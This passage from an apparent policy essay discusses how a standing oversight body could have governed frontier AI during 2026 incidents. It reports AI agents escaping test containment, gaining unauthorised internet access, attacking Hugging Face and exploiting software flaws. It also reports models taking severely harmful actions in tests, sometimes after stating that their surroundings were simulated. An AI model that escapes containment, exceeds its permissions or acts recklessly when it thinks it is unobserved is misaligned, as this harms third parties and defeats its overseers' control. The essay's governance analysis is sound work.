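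Filters and conditions of release depend much more on what the finished model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on 7 August the company judged that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, and that by 1 September further tests had convinced the company that it did. Nobody could have known in February which model would reach this level first, or when.

Later that month OpenAI delayed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent useful, but it also helped to cause the July attack. In February the body would have had to guess where to set any limit on persistence.

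Waiting for measurements is no guarantee either. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how recklessly Claude Mythos 5 could behave, because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with a setting that showed some signs of being simulated and others of being real. When the company later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A regulator could set a limit on this kind of figure, but only after someone had thought of the test. Even then, the result might not apply to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

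A trigger is best for measures that are too burdensome to impose on every model. OpenAI used something like a trigger with Astra. Once it had decided that the model might be Critical, it required the strictest isolation for Astra and monitored all its use with tools, including use outside training and evaluation. A body could have written this rule in February without knowing which model it would apply to. The rule would have had to cover any model that may have Critical ability, because OpenAI confirmed its first judgement of Astra only after three and a half weeks.

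One developer's incident can also trigger checks by the others. Anthropic found its first three cases within a day or so of starting to look, and it looked only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had told other developers about the unauthorised internet access in late May, those developers could have checked their own tests eight weeks earlier.

### Between meetings

The body's second regular meeting would have been in late September, around the time WHO chose its southern strains. By then OpenAI had paused training twice and rewritten many of its research rules. The agents had taken only two months to get from their first note, on 12 May, to the attack on Hugging Face, so a six-month cycle is much too slow to contain an escape.

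But late September would have been a fairly good time to meet to set lasting rules. METR had published its investigation on 26 August and Anthropic a fuller assessment in September, so the body would have had far better evidence than in July. It could have required every developer to adopt the strongest precautions instead of leaving each to write its own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal from October, recommends similar timing, with governments establishing agreed safeguards now and strengthening them as they learn.

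An emergency session could deal with events between the scheduled meetings, if someone reports them to the body in time. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July under California's 15-day limit, in the middle of the attack. New York's 72-hour limit would have made it due on 30 June, more than a week before the agents regained internet access. Either deadline helps only if the law counts an escape from a test as an incident before anyone has suffered serious harm.

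The session would then have to act on incomplete and possibly wrong information. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. If the session had made permanent rules from the July account, it would have concentrated on network settings and neglected the models' behaviour. It would do better to leave permanent changes to the next regular meeting and order a brief halt that lapses unless the members renew it. OpenAI's own pause in September lasted eleven days.

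To decide whether to renew a halt, the members would need investigators with access to the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They first arrived eight days after the disclosure, and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says it left out almost nothing else important to the conclusions.

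The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's later agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. An emergency body should settle access, confidentiality and the right to publish before an incident, and keep a few investigators with no ties to the developer on call.

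It would also have to keep some findings secret for a while, because a public account of how agents got out could help others exploit the same flaw. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of its internal software service about one flaw that the agents had used, and two days later the agents were exploiting a different one.
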